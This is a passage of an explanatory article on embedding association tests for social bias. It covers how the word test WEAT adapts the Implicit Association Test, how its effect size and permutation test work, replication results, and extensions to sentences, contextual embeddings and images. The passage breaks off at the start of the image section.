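# Embedding association tests from words to images: what similarity scores show about bias

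## What are embeddings, and what did researchers borrow from the Implicit Association Test?

An embedding association test checks whether a computer model places one social group closer than another to words or images with a given meaning, such as "pleasant" or "career". The model represents each word, picture or recording as a list of numbers, and the test compares those lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the first such test, for single words, in the 2017 paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They based it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological test in which people sort words or pictures against the clock. Other researchers have since built versions for sentences, images, speech and video.

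People are interested in these tests mostly because they worry about what gets built on top of the models. A program that searches for programmers to hire by comparing embeddings might rank documents with women's names lower if those names lie further from "programmer". A difference in distance doesn't establish that the program would do this in practice.

### How a model turns words into numbers

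Researchers call such a list of numbers an embedding, or a vector. Word embeddings rest on an idea from 1950s linguistics called the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the word "ongchoi" in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts.

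The simplest way to automate that guess is to count. A program finds every occurrence of a word in a large body of text (a corpus) and tallies the four words on either side. In Wikipedia, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "information" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 3,325 times. Each word's tallies form a vector. From the counts alone, the vectors for "cherry" and "strawberry" come out similar, as do those for "digital" and "information".

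Count vectors are unwieldy, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary and zeros in most of them. Newer methods produce short vectors, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers. One of the best known, word2vec, works by prediction:

1. It gives every word a random vector to start with. (Strictly it gives each word two, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as a neighbour.)
2. It moves through the text. On meeting "apricot" beside "jam", it shifts the vectors of the two words to make them more alike.
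3. It draws a few words at random, perhaps "Tolstoy", and shifts their vectors away from that of "apricot".
4. It repeats this over the whole corpus.

"Strawberry" also occurs beside "jam", so the same process moves "strawberry" and "apricot" close together, even if no sentence contains both. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish first-order co-occurrence, where two words appear near each other ("wrote" and "book"), from second-order co-occurrence, where two words have similar neighbours ("wrote" and "said"). This matters for bias tests because a woman's name can lie near "family" even if the two never appear side by side.

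Words can also be close in different ways. "Coffee" and "cup" share almost no features but belong to the same everyday event. The kind of closeness the program measures depends on its window, the number of words it includes on either side of a given word. The nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools when the window is two words, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it is five.

Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors from GloVe, a method that builds vectors from how often words occur near each other across a whole corpus. Each vector had 300 numbers, and the corpus was a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). These vectors are static, so "mouse" has a single vector that covers both the animal and the computer device. Today's language models adjust a word's vector to its sentence, but they still contain something like static vectors. Boleda (2026) explains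 in *Distributional Semantics* that a large language model processes text in layers, with token embeddings at the bottom that amount to its lexicon.

### Cosine similarity

To say how close two vectors are, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + …).

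Suppose a model had only two dimensions and placed "love" at (3, 4), "rose" at (4, 3) and "wasp" at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5.

- "rose" and "love": (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- "wasp" and "love": (4×3 − 3×4) / (5×5) = 0/25 = 0

The rose vector points in nearly the same direction as the love vector, and the wasp vector is at a right angle to the love vector. A vector pointing the opposite way from "love", such as (−3, −4), would score −1 against it, the lowest possible value.

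The cosine divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths because frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and the dot product alone would make them look similar to everything. Doubling "rose" to (8, 6) doubles its dot product with "love" to 48, but the cosine is still 0.96 (48/50).

A cosine of 0.96 is hard to interpret beyond "more than 0". In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the 2017 paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concede that such similarities "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". They therefore interpreted only comparisons, asking whether one group of words is nearer than another to a third group. The IAT makes the same kind of comparison.

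### An IAT session

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the test with a thought experiment. A person first says "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, as fast as possible, which is easy. The person then says "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Responding to only faces or only names is as simple as before, but most people would expect to slow down or make mistakes when faces and names alternate. The slowdown indicates how strongly the person associates the faces with the names.

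In the flowers-and-insects version, the participant sits at a computer with one finger on a left key and one on a right key. Words or pictures appear one at a time, and the only instruction is to sort each into its category. The table lists the seven blocks as described in *DscoreApp* (Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto, 2020), with the number of trials in each taken from *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*.

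| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers | Insects | 20 |
| 2 | Good | Bad | 20 |
| 3 | Flowers or good | Insects or bad | 20 |
| 4 | Flowers or good | Insects or bad | 40 |
| 5 | Insects | Flowers | 20 |
| 6 | Insects or good | Flowers or bad | 20 |
| 7 | Insects or good | Flowers or bad | 40 |

Participants learn the keys in blocks 1, 2 and 5, and the measurement comes from the other four blocks. In blocks 3 and 4, they press the same key for "tulip" and "happy", while in blocks 6 and 7 they press the same key for "wasp" and "happy". Someone who links flowers with good things should find the first arrangement easier and answer faster. Some participants get the two arrangements in the opposite order, since practice with one can affect the other.

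To calculate the usual score, D, researchers subtract the average response time in block 3 from that in block 6 and divide the difference by the standard deviation of all response times in those two blocks. They do the same for blocks 4 and 7, then average the two results. If a participant took 700 milliseconds on average under the first arrangement and 850 under the second, with a standard deviation of 300 in both comparisons, D would be 150/300, or 0.5.

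Greenwald and colleagues applied the test to race by replacing flowers and insects with first names that Americans recognise as Black (Latonya, Tashika) or White (Meredith, Heather). The other words were pleasant, such as "lucky" and "honor", or unpleasant, such as "poison" and "grief". In one arrangement, Black names share a key with pleasant words and White names share a key with unpleasant words. In the other, the pairings are reversed. Under the test's assumptions, a participant who is faster in the second arrangement has a stronger link between White and pleasant than between Black and pleasant. Because both pairings change together, the difference in speed is a relative measure and cannot separate warmth towards one group from coldness towards the other.

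Participants in the Implicit Association Test are not asked what they think of either group. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) recommends using "implicit" to mean that the test measures an association indirectly, which leaves open whether the association is unconscious. The paper also warns against treating one sitting as a diagnosis of one person, and psychologists still dispute what the scores reveal about people.

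### Similarity in place of speed

Caliskan and colleagues kept the IAT's word lists and double comparison but replaced its response times. Instead of timing a person sorting "tulip" with "happy", they computed the cosine between the two words' vectors. They called this the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It has two target sets, whose associations are being tested (flowers and insects, or two groups of names), and two attribute sets to compare them with (pleasant and unpleasant words). The test combines all the cosines into one score.

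Many words in the original lists have more than one meaning. "Iris" can mean a flower or a part of the eye, and "cricket" can mean an insect or a game. Averaging over a whole set of words reduces the noise from these other meanings.

Cosine similarity can stand in for response time if both reflect how closely meanings are related. A quick response suggests that two ideas are close in the mind, and a high cosine suggests that two words are used in similar ways. The analogy has some support, since people respond faster to "doctor" just after reading "hospital", an effect called priming, and distances between word vectors track such effects well. But it still assumes that similarity between words in people's language represents the associations in those people's minds, as Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) explain in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*

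The IAT score arises from a conflict, such as when a person under time pressure has to press the "good" key for a wasp. A table of vectors has no equivalent of the person's reaction time, the pressure, the conflict or the mistakes. The cosine between two stored vectors is fixed, so it is the same each time anyone computes it.

WEAT also has no sample of people. An IAT study tests many participants, each over many trials, so it can measure how much people differ. With word vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write, "there is no notion of test subjects". They compare this to knowing the average association of everyone who wrote the corpus without being able to see the variation around it. Those writers are whoever published on the web, and they represent no particular population. WEAT still reports an effect size and a p-value, as IAT studies do, but it calculates them from differences between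 words, so an effect size of 1.2 from a WEAT is not the same quantity as an effect size of 1.2 from an IAT.

Methods such as word2vec start from random numbers, so two training runs on the same text can give somewhat different vectors. That variation comes from the algorithm, so repeated runs are not a substitute for the human participants in the Implicit Association Test.

Text also mixes what people say without thinking with what they choose to say. Wang and colleagues, one of whom co-invented the IAT, object that WEAT scores therefore blend explicit and implicit bias. A reader commenting on *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, the Princeton CITP blog post that announced the 2016 draft, argued that a text criticising the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in the vectors.

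### Bias inside a model and bias in what a system does

WEAT is an intrinsic measure, which means it computes bias from a model's internal representations. Extrinsic measures look at what a system does in a task. *Choose Your Lenses (2022)* divides extrinsic measures into those that compare a system's answers with correct ones and those that need no correct answers. The first kind can show whether a hate-speech filter wrongly flags harmless posts more often when Black authors wrote them. The second kind includes the gap between the probabilities a language model gives to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer".

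It is much harder to tell who is harmed, and how, from a cosine similarity than from the filter, which removes posts people had every right to publish. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings (2024)* treats this as a problem for the validity of intrinsic measures and as the reason to check them against extrinsic ones.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text (2022)* uses the usual terms for a second distinction, between representational and allocational harm. Representational harm is unequal portrayal, as when a system describes a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Allocational harm is unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, such as loans and jobs. Unequal error rates don't fit neatly into either category, and the paper treats them separately as capability fairness. For example, a speech recogniser that fails more often for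 one accent gives some people a worse service without demeaning them or denying them a loan.

Extrinsic measures can detect harms of portrayal as well as harms of allocation. If a chatbot writes insulting stories about a group, it does representational harm, and only an extrinsic measure that looks at the stories would detect it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* lists representational harms among extrinsic harms. Still, *Your fairness may vary (2021)* says that the two distinctions correlate well, with intrinsic measures corresponding to portrayal and extrinsic ones to allocation.

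Researchers disagree about whether a skewed set of vectors is itself a harm. Jurafsky and Martin treat the associations that WEAT detects as an example of representational harm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes such biases as latent, causing harm only when someone adapts the model and uses it. The second view seems better for word vectors, because the public will never read a list of 300 numbers.

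### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of these tests often slide between three statements, each of which needs its own evidence.

Compared with men's names, women's names in this model lie closer to family words than to career words. A valid similarity score is enough to establish this association.

The predictive claim is that models with higher scores treat women and men more unequally in some task. To show this, researchers have to measure both the scores and the unequal treatment across a range of models and check whether they rise and fall together.

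To show that the association causes the unequal treatment, someone has to change the association, keep everything else the same as far as possible, and see whether the outcome changes.

Association scores can predict a model's decisions even if the associations don't cause them. The same lopsided text might shape the model's vectors and, separately, its decisions, so correcting the vectors would not change the decisions. An association might also do real damage in one hiring system even though scores predict nothing across hiring systems in general, because other parts of those systems differ so much.

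Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* that biased predictions don't necessarily lead to unequal outcomes. If a model scores one group of applicants slightly lower on average, the effect depends on how many interview places the employer has to fill. The gap excludes nobody if there is room for everyone, but it may decide who gets an interview if there is only one place.

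Early work already moved from claims about associations to claims about their consequences. In comparing their work with a study of résumés, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed that a name's closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an interview invitation, then wrote of names being more or less likely to receive one. The published paper used more careful terms, calling the associations "stereotyped" and reserving "prejudiced" for actions based on them. The Princeton CITP post went further and recommended leaving a system's representation of language alone while changing how, or whether, the system acts on it, which makes sense only if an association can exist without its consequences.

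*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models (2026)* still assumes that allocational bias is "a direct consequence of representational bias". *Characteristics of Harmful Text* says only that representational harms are often upstream of allocational ones. This claim is easier to defend because it allows for systems in which representational harms never lead to allocational ones.

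## How does the word test turn similarities into a bias score?

WEAT begins with one target word at a time. To score "tulip", a researcher averages its cosines with all the pleasant words, averages its cosines with all the unpleasant words, and subtracts the unpleasant average from the pleasant one. Caliskan and colleagues call the result the word's association with the attributes:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

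Here w is the target word and A and B are the two attribute sets. If "tulip" had an average cosine of 0.20 with the pleasant words and 0.14 with the unpleasant ones, its association would be 0.06. A negative association means the word is closer to the unpleasant words. An association of zero means it is equally close to both sets, whether it is near both or far from both.

### The effect size

WEAT then compares two target sets of equal size, X and Y, such as flowers and insects. It produces two numbers. The test statistic S adds up the associations in each set and subtracts:

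S = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

The effect size d uses averages, and divides by how much the associations vary:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Suppose two flower words have associations of 0.06 and 0.04, and two insect words have 0.01 and −0.01.

1. The flowers average 0.05 and the insects average 0, so the gap between the sets is 0.05.
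2. All four words together average 0.025. They lie 0.035, 0.015, −0.015 and −0.035 from that average.
3. The squares of those distances average 0.000725, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.0269.
4. The effect size is 0.05 / 0.0269, or about 1.86.

Dividing every association by ten gives the flowers 0.006 and 0.004 and the insects 0.001 and −0.001. The gap shrinks to 0.005, but the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, so d is still 1.86. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the associations separate the two sets, not how large the difference in cosine is.

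Adding the same amount to every association doesn't change d either. If all four words moved 0.3 closer to "pleasant", both sets would be firmly on the pleasant side and the effect size would still be 1.86. A high d means only that X leans further towards A than Y does, and the IAT has the same limitation.

### Why d stops at 2

With equal sets, d can never go above 2 or below −2. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, give a formal proof, but the four-word example is enough to see the reason. The overall average, 0.025, lies halfway between the two set averages, so each set average is 0.025 away from it. Within each set, the words lie 0.01 either side of their own average. The total variance is the sum of these two sources of variation:

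0.025² + 0.01² = 0.000625 + 0.0001 = 0.000725

More generally, let g be the distance from each set's average to the overall average, and let V be the average variance inside the sets. If X has the higher average, then

d = 2g / √(g² + V)

The square root can't be smaller than g, so d can't be larger than 2. It reaches 2 only when V is zero, which means that all the words in X have the same association and all the words in Y share a lower one. If all the words in both sets have the same association, the formula divides zero by zero and d is undefined. Schröder and colleagues object that a bias score ought to be 0 in this case. They also prove that d can be 0 while individual words lean strongly one way.

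This ceiling makes d different from Cohen's d, the effect size psychologists usually report. For two separate groups, Cohen's d normally divides the gap by the variation inside the groups, so it has no upper limit. In the four-word example it would be about 3.5. The usual labels for Cohen's d (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) don't apply to the word test's d, because it divides by a different quantity and can't exceed 2.

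The 2017 paper doesn't specify which of the two common definitions of "standard deviation" it uses. The calculation above used the population version, which divides the sum of squares by the number of words. The sample version divides by one less and would give 1.61 for the same four words. Will Lowe, who helped Caliskan and colleagues design their significance tests, later wrote software to rerun all ten of them. His code, in *WEFAT via simple item bootstrap*, uses the sample version. Its output, in *Replication* on R-universe, a site that distributes statistical software, matches the published effect sizes, so the 2017 figures almost certainly use the sample version too. That version slightly lowers the maximum effect size, to 1.94 for two sets of eight words.

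### The permutation test

An effect size from a handful of words could be luck. To check, WEAT pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every other possible way, and recomputes S for each split. If the labels "flower" and "insect" had nothing to do with the associations, the real split should be nothing special. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger S than the real one:

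p = share of splits (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) > S(X, Y)

The test is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the predicted direction.

The four words in the example can be split in six ways, with S values of 0.10, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.10. The real split gives 0.10, and no other split gives a higher value, so the formula gives a p-value of 0. This overstates the evidence, because a split chosen at random has a one in six chance of scoring as high. If the real split is also counted, p is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the effect size of 1.86 is not statistically significant.

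The problem disappears with more words. Two sets of eight have 12,870 splits and two sets of 25 have about 126 trillion, so researchers usually try a random selection of them, as Lowe's rerun did with 1,000.

Caliskan and colleagues write that they permute the attribute words, but their formula permutes the target words and keeps the attribute words fixed. Lowe's code follows the formula. The mistake in the published description could confuse anyone who programs the test from it.

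Significance depends on the number of words as well as on how well they separate, so d and p can rank two results differently. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size does not guarantee stronger significance. For example, in the supplement where Caliskan and colleagues repeated their tests with different vectors, a test with 32 names in each set had a d of 0.58 and a p-value of about 0.01, while a test with eight words in each set had a d of 0.97 and a p-value of 0.027.

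The p-value also applies only to these words in these vectors. A low p-value means that few other ways of dividing the same list of words would produce as strong a separation. It doesn't measure whether vectors from another crawl of the web would give the same result.

### The ten tests of 2017

Bryson (2017), in *FAQ for our semantics paper*, compares the ready-made GloVe vectors to people who take an IAT, because the researcher tests both as they are. Using publicly available vectors made the results easier to reproduce and closer to what real applications might contain. Caliskan and colleagues chose the largest of the four collections that GloVe's developers offered, partly because it had vectors for fairly uncommon names. It covers 2.2 million distinct tokens, and GloVe built each vector from the words that occur within a ten-word window.

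They then looked for IATs that dealt with attitudes across society in general and used words instead of pictures, and found eight. Two other tests used names from a field experiment on hiring, which has no IAT result to compare with. The table gives the number of words in each set in brackets. The cosine gap is the difference between the two sets' mean associations, calculated here by dividing the test statistic in Lowe's rerun by the number of words in a target set.

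| Test | Target sets | Attribute sets | IAT effect size | WEAT effect size | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers, insects (25) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25) | 1.35 | 1.50 | 0.090 |
| 2 | Musical instruments, weapons (25) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25) | 1.66 | 1.53 | 0.092 |
| 3 | European American, African American names (32) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25) | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.051 |
| 4 | The same groups, names from the hiring experiment (16) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25) | none | 1.50 | 0.045 |
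| 5 | As in test 4 (16) | Pleasant, unpleasant, shorter lists (8) | none | 1.28 | 0.057 |
| 6 | Male, female names (8) | Career, family (8) | 0.72 | 1.81 | 0.158 |
| 7 | Maths, arts (8) | Male, female terms (8) | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.025 |
| 8 | Science, arts (8) | Male, female terms (8) | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.043 |
| 9 | Mental, physical disease (6) | Temporary, permanent (7) | 1.01 | 1.38 | 0.084 |
| 10 | Young, old people's names (8) | Pleasant, unpleasant (8) | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.048 |

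In every row, the first target set is more closely associated with the first attribute set. All ten results are significant, with p-values from below 10⁻⁸ for the names in test 3 to 0.018 for maths and arts.

The flower and instrument tests served as a check on the method, because it is uncontroversial that people prefer flowers to insects, for example. In the other tests, the career list includes "executive", "salary" and "office", and the family list includes "home", "parents" and "wedding". The science list includes "Einstein" and "NASA", and the arts list includes "Shakespeare".

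For the first test of racial associations, the original IAT had 50 names for each group. The team dropped 18 African American names that were too rare in the web crawl to have vectors, then removed 18 European American names at random to keep the sets equal. The test therefore covers only the more common African American names.

The names in tests 4 and 5 come from Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Caliskan and colleagues found that the same European American names were closer to pleasant words. They presented this as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain the employers' behaviour, although they had no data on any employer's associations.

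These two tests also show that d is a poor measure of distance. Flowers and insects have the same effect size as the hiring experiment's names, 1.50, but twice the cosine gap. When the team kept those names and switched to the shorter lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, the gap grew from 0.045 to 0.057 while the effect size fell from 1.50 to 1.28, so whether the new lists made the bias look larger or smaller depends on the measure used.

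Some of the borrowed lists look odd. The "mental disease" set has six adjectives for low mood, from "sad" to "depressed", while the "physical disease" set is mostly nouns, such as "influenza" and "virus". The words for permanence include "chronic", which is common in writing about physical illness, so the result may reflect medical vocabulary as much as beliefs about how long each kind of illness lasts.

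The WEAT and IAT columns agree in direction on every test, but not in size. The association of men with careers and women with family has the highest WEAT score and the lowest IAT score. Across the eight tests that have both scores, the correlation is about −0.14, so tests with stronger results in people did not tend to have stronger results in the vectors. Eight pairs are too few to conclude much more, but the mismatch supports Caliskan and colleagues' warning that the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

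### The same tests on other vectors

In the supplement to the 2017 paper, the team repeated all the experiments with word2vec vectors from about 100 billion tokens of Google News. Nine of the ten results were again significant. The exception was the test of young and old people's names, where d fell from 1.21 to −0.08. The 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had reported significant effects in all the experiments with word2vec, which the published version corrected. The racial result from the original IAT names also weakened, from 1.41 to 0.58. The team noted that uncommon words, especially names, occur less often in the smaller corpus, which makes their vectors noisier.

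Rare names are probably not the whole explanation. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) used the same text, English Wikipedia, and changed only the method for building vectors. With GloVe, the three tests of racial associations gave effect sizes from 1.16 to 1.40. With CBOW, a form of word2vec, they gave −0.28 to −0.36, and with fastText, which also uses fragments of words, −0.09 to −0.18. None of these CBOW or fastText results was significant. The career and family test gave effect sizes between 1.75 and 1.83 with all three methods.

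Lauscher and Glavaš also translated the tests into six other languages and ran them on fastText vectors from each language's Wikipedia. The career and family result appeared in every language, with scores from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian. The link between men and science was less consistent, and in German it was almost absent, at 0.05. They left out the racial tests in these languages because most of the American names had no vectors.

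The ten results differ in how much they depend on the method used to build the word vectors. The gender association with career and family appears with almost any method. The racial association is strong in GloVe but can vanish when another algorithm processes the same text, so it is hard to treat a WEAT score as a direct measure of what the text contains.

Researchers still use the 2017 word sets. *RPAM* (2026) uses them as a benchmark for language models, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reruns all ten tests on GloVe and word2vec to see which results hold when the geometry of the vectors changes.

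### Scoring one word at a time

WEAT compares two groups, but sometimes a researcher wants a score for a single word, such as how strongly "nurse" leans towards women. For this Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It keeps the difference between two mean cosines and changes the denominator:

score(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B)

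Because there is only one target, the variation now comes from the attribute words. The same ceiling argument applies, so with equal attribute sets the score lies between −2 and 2. Later papers call this single-category test SC-WEAT, or SC-EAT when it covers more than words.

In Lowe's rerun, with female terms as A and male terms as B, "Courtney" scores 1.11, "Kelly" 0.99, "Jamie" 0.08 and "Jesse" −0.62. A positive score means the name is closer to words such as "she" and "daughter" than to words such as "he" and "son".

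The team designed WEFAT to compare such scores with facts about the world. For occupations, they used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the percentage of women in each job in 2015. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and discarded occupations they couldn't reduce to a single word. That left 50, including "plumber", "librarian" and "hygienist". The correlation between an occupation's score and its percentage of women was 0.90, so a straight line through the scores accounts for about 81% of the variation in the percentages.

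The occupation scores from GloVe and word2vec had a correlation of 0.88, so the agreement with the labour statistics is unlikely to be peculiar to one algorithm.

The second comparison used 50 first names shared by men and women, with data from the 1990 census. The team took the most popular names from each 10% band of the gender balance. Some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words, and GloVe gives both uses the same vector. To reduce this problem, the team removed the 20% of names whose vectors were farthest from the average of all the name vectors. The correlation was 0.84. The team suggested that it was lower than for occupations because the census data were older.

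Lowe could not work out how the team turned the census figures into the percentages on their graph. The manual for his software, R-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), describes the gender score in the original files as "derived (somehow)". He used Social Security records instead and got a correlation of 0.855, so the finding doesn't depend on that conversion.

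Caliskan and colleagues call these associations "veridical", meaning that they match the facts. They reflect which jobs have more women, but don't show whether women are suited to those jobs or why they hold them.

### What Caliskan and colleagues claimed

Their central claim was that ordinary text contains recoverable traces of human biases, and that standard machine learning picks them up. They stressed that they had reproduced every IAT association they tested. From this they suggested that all implicit human biases might show up in the statistics of language, but said this needed further research. Their evidence for this broad idea came from eight IATs, all of which had suitable word lists.

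They also argued that researchers should rule out that a person simply absorbed the pattern while learning the language before explaining a prejudiced decision by the person's explicit beliefs or by institutions. They called this a null hypothesis, a starting assumption for others to test. Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, wrote that the study had shown only that children could learn prejudice from word use, not that they do.

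The paper says that a system that learns enough language to understand and produce it will also acquire historic associations, some of them objectionable. It is more tentative about consequences, saying that a program for screening résumés "may" produce prejudiced outcomes. The only working system whose behaviour it reports is Google Translate. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate rendered a pair of Turkish sentences as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The team saw the same pattern in translations from Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. They did not compute association scores for the translation system, so the example doesn't link a WEAT score to a translation error.

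The title also changed, from "Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases" in the 2016 draft to "Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" in the 2017 published paper. Ten tests on existing vectors could show that those vectors had the associations, but not that all vectors made from human language must have them.

The team also did not claim that the associations are true. Bryson wrote that the worst response she had heard was that the work proved prejudices right. She countered with another strong IAT result, in which people link "good" with the right hand and "bad" with the left, although for centuries almost nobody in Europe has believed that anything is wrong with the left side of the body.

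She also described a result from the original IAT research that they could not try to reproduce, in which Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each found it easier to pair their own group's names with pleasant words. A matching WEAT would need separate sets of vectors from text written by each group, but nobody could tell which parts of the web either group had written.

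## How was the test carried over to sentences, images, speech and video?

WEAT's formulas work on any vectors, so researchers have kept its target sets, attribute sets and effect size d, and replaced the words with sentences, photographs, recordings and videos. GloVe supplied one vector for each word, but with other models and media, researchers have to choose which items represent a concept such as "pleasant" and which of a model's many internal vectors represents each item.

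### Sentences

Models such as ELMo, GPT and BERT, which appeared in 2018, compute a new vector for a word such as "Katie" in every sentence. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore tested whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts the words from the 2017 tests into short templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie", "Jamel is here" and "There is love". They called the templates "semantically bleached" because the wording adds as little meaning as possible to the inserted word.

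The test needs a single vector for each sentence, and the team obtained it differently for each model. For the simplest model, which only looks up GloVe vectors, they averaged the vectors of all the words. For ELMo, they averaged over the words and then added up the layers. For GPT, they took the vector at the end of the sentence, and for BERT, the vector of a special marker that the model places at the beginning.

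With the GloVe model, the racial test on single words gives a d of 1.41, as it did in 2017, but the sentence version gives 0.52 with the same word vectors. The templates probably add variation within each set of names, which increases the standard deviation that d divides by. Sentence tests nevertheless reached significance more often than word tests. Each name appears in several sentences, and the permutation test treats every sentence as a separate item, so the test has more items to shuffle but no more names.

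Sentences can also express ideas that single words can't. May and colleagues adapted an experiment on the "double bind", in which people find a woman who clearly succeeds in a typically male job less likeable than a man in the same position, and less competent than him if her success is ambiguous. They compared sentences such as "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills" with sentences about the engineer's character. After they corrected for the number of tests, only control versions without the engineering context gave significant results, so they did not detect the part of the stereotype that depends on context.

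The newer models scored lower on most tests, but May and colleagues warned against reading this as less bias because some of the results made little sense. The maths and science tests should give similar results, since both contrast a technical field with the arts. On the sentence versions, however, BERT had p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14, and GPT had 0.89 and 0.0001. ELMo's p-values on the three racial tests were 1, 0.97 and 0.0001, although the third test has the fewest words and should be the least likely to give a significant result.

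SEAT depends on the assumptions that the templates are neutral and that the model represents the sentences in a set as one coherent concept. May and colleagues concluded that the second assumption was false for some models. They suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for these models. In their view, SEAT can show that a bias is present but not that it is absent.

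### Many contexts for each word

A vector for a whole sentence mixes the inserted word with the words around it. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the sentences but used only the inserted word's vector. In their 21 tests of groups defined by both race and gender, 71% of the results were significant in the expected direction for the smaller version of BERT, compared with 38% for the larger one.

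Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped the templates. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) treats a word's association as something that varies from sentence to sentence, and estimates the whole range:

1. Collect Reddit comments from 2014 that contain the test words.
2. Run each sentence through the model and keep the vector of the test word.
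3. Choose one of these vectors at random for every word and calculate d as in WEAT.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average.

The weights come from meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining separate studies:

pooled d = (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + …) / (v₁ + v₂ + …), where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance of the word associations within draw i, and σ² is the estimated variance of the effect sizes between draws. Vᵢ is probably much smaller than σ² because it is measured in units of cosine. If so, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to an ordinary average.

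The table compares SEAT's sentence scores with CEAT's pooled scores on three tests. The comparison is only rough because the two teams used different sizes of BERT.

| Test | ELMo, SEAT | ELMo, CEAT | BERT, SEAT | BERT, CEAT | GPT, SEAT | GPT, CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 0.42 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | −0.38 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
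| Male and female names, career and family | −0.38 | 1.27 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

ELMo associates women with careers in one test and men with careers in the other. The tests use the same words but differ in the text around those words and in which of ELMo's vectors they use.

Guo and Caliskan ranked ELMo as the most biased of four models, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. Models that adapt a word's vector more strongly to its sentence scored lower, and they suggested that this adaptation dilutes general stereotypes. The scores may also reflect anisotropy, which differs between these models. GPT-2's low score is hard to interpret because the model also fails one of the uncontroversial tests. Its pooled d for musical instruments and weapons is −0.27, which puts weapons closer to "pleasant".

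CEAT's p-values are less informative than they look because thousands of draws make the average very precise. Most are below 10⁻³⁰, and even a pooled d of −0.01 counts as significant. Five results were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000. This precision also applies only to the kind of text sampled. CEAT assumes that Reddit comments represent the contexts in which people normally use these words, but Guo and Caliskan acknowledged that Reddit reflects its users' biases.

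### Photographs

The Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) uses images instead of words. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied it to two models trained on 1.2 million web images without using their labels. iGPT treats a tiny image as a sequence of pixels and learns to predict the next pixel. SimCLRv2 learns to match altered copies of the same image, such as cropped or blurred ones.

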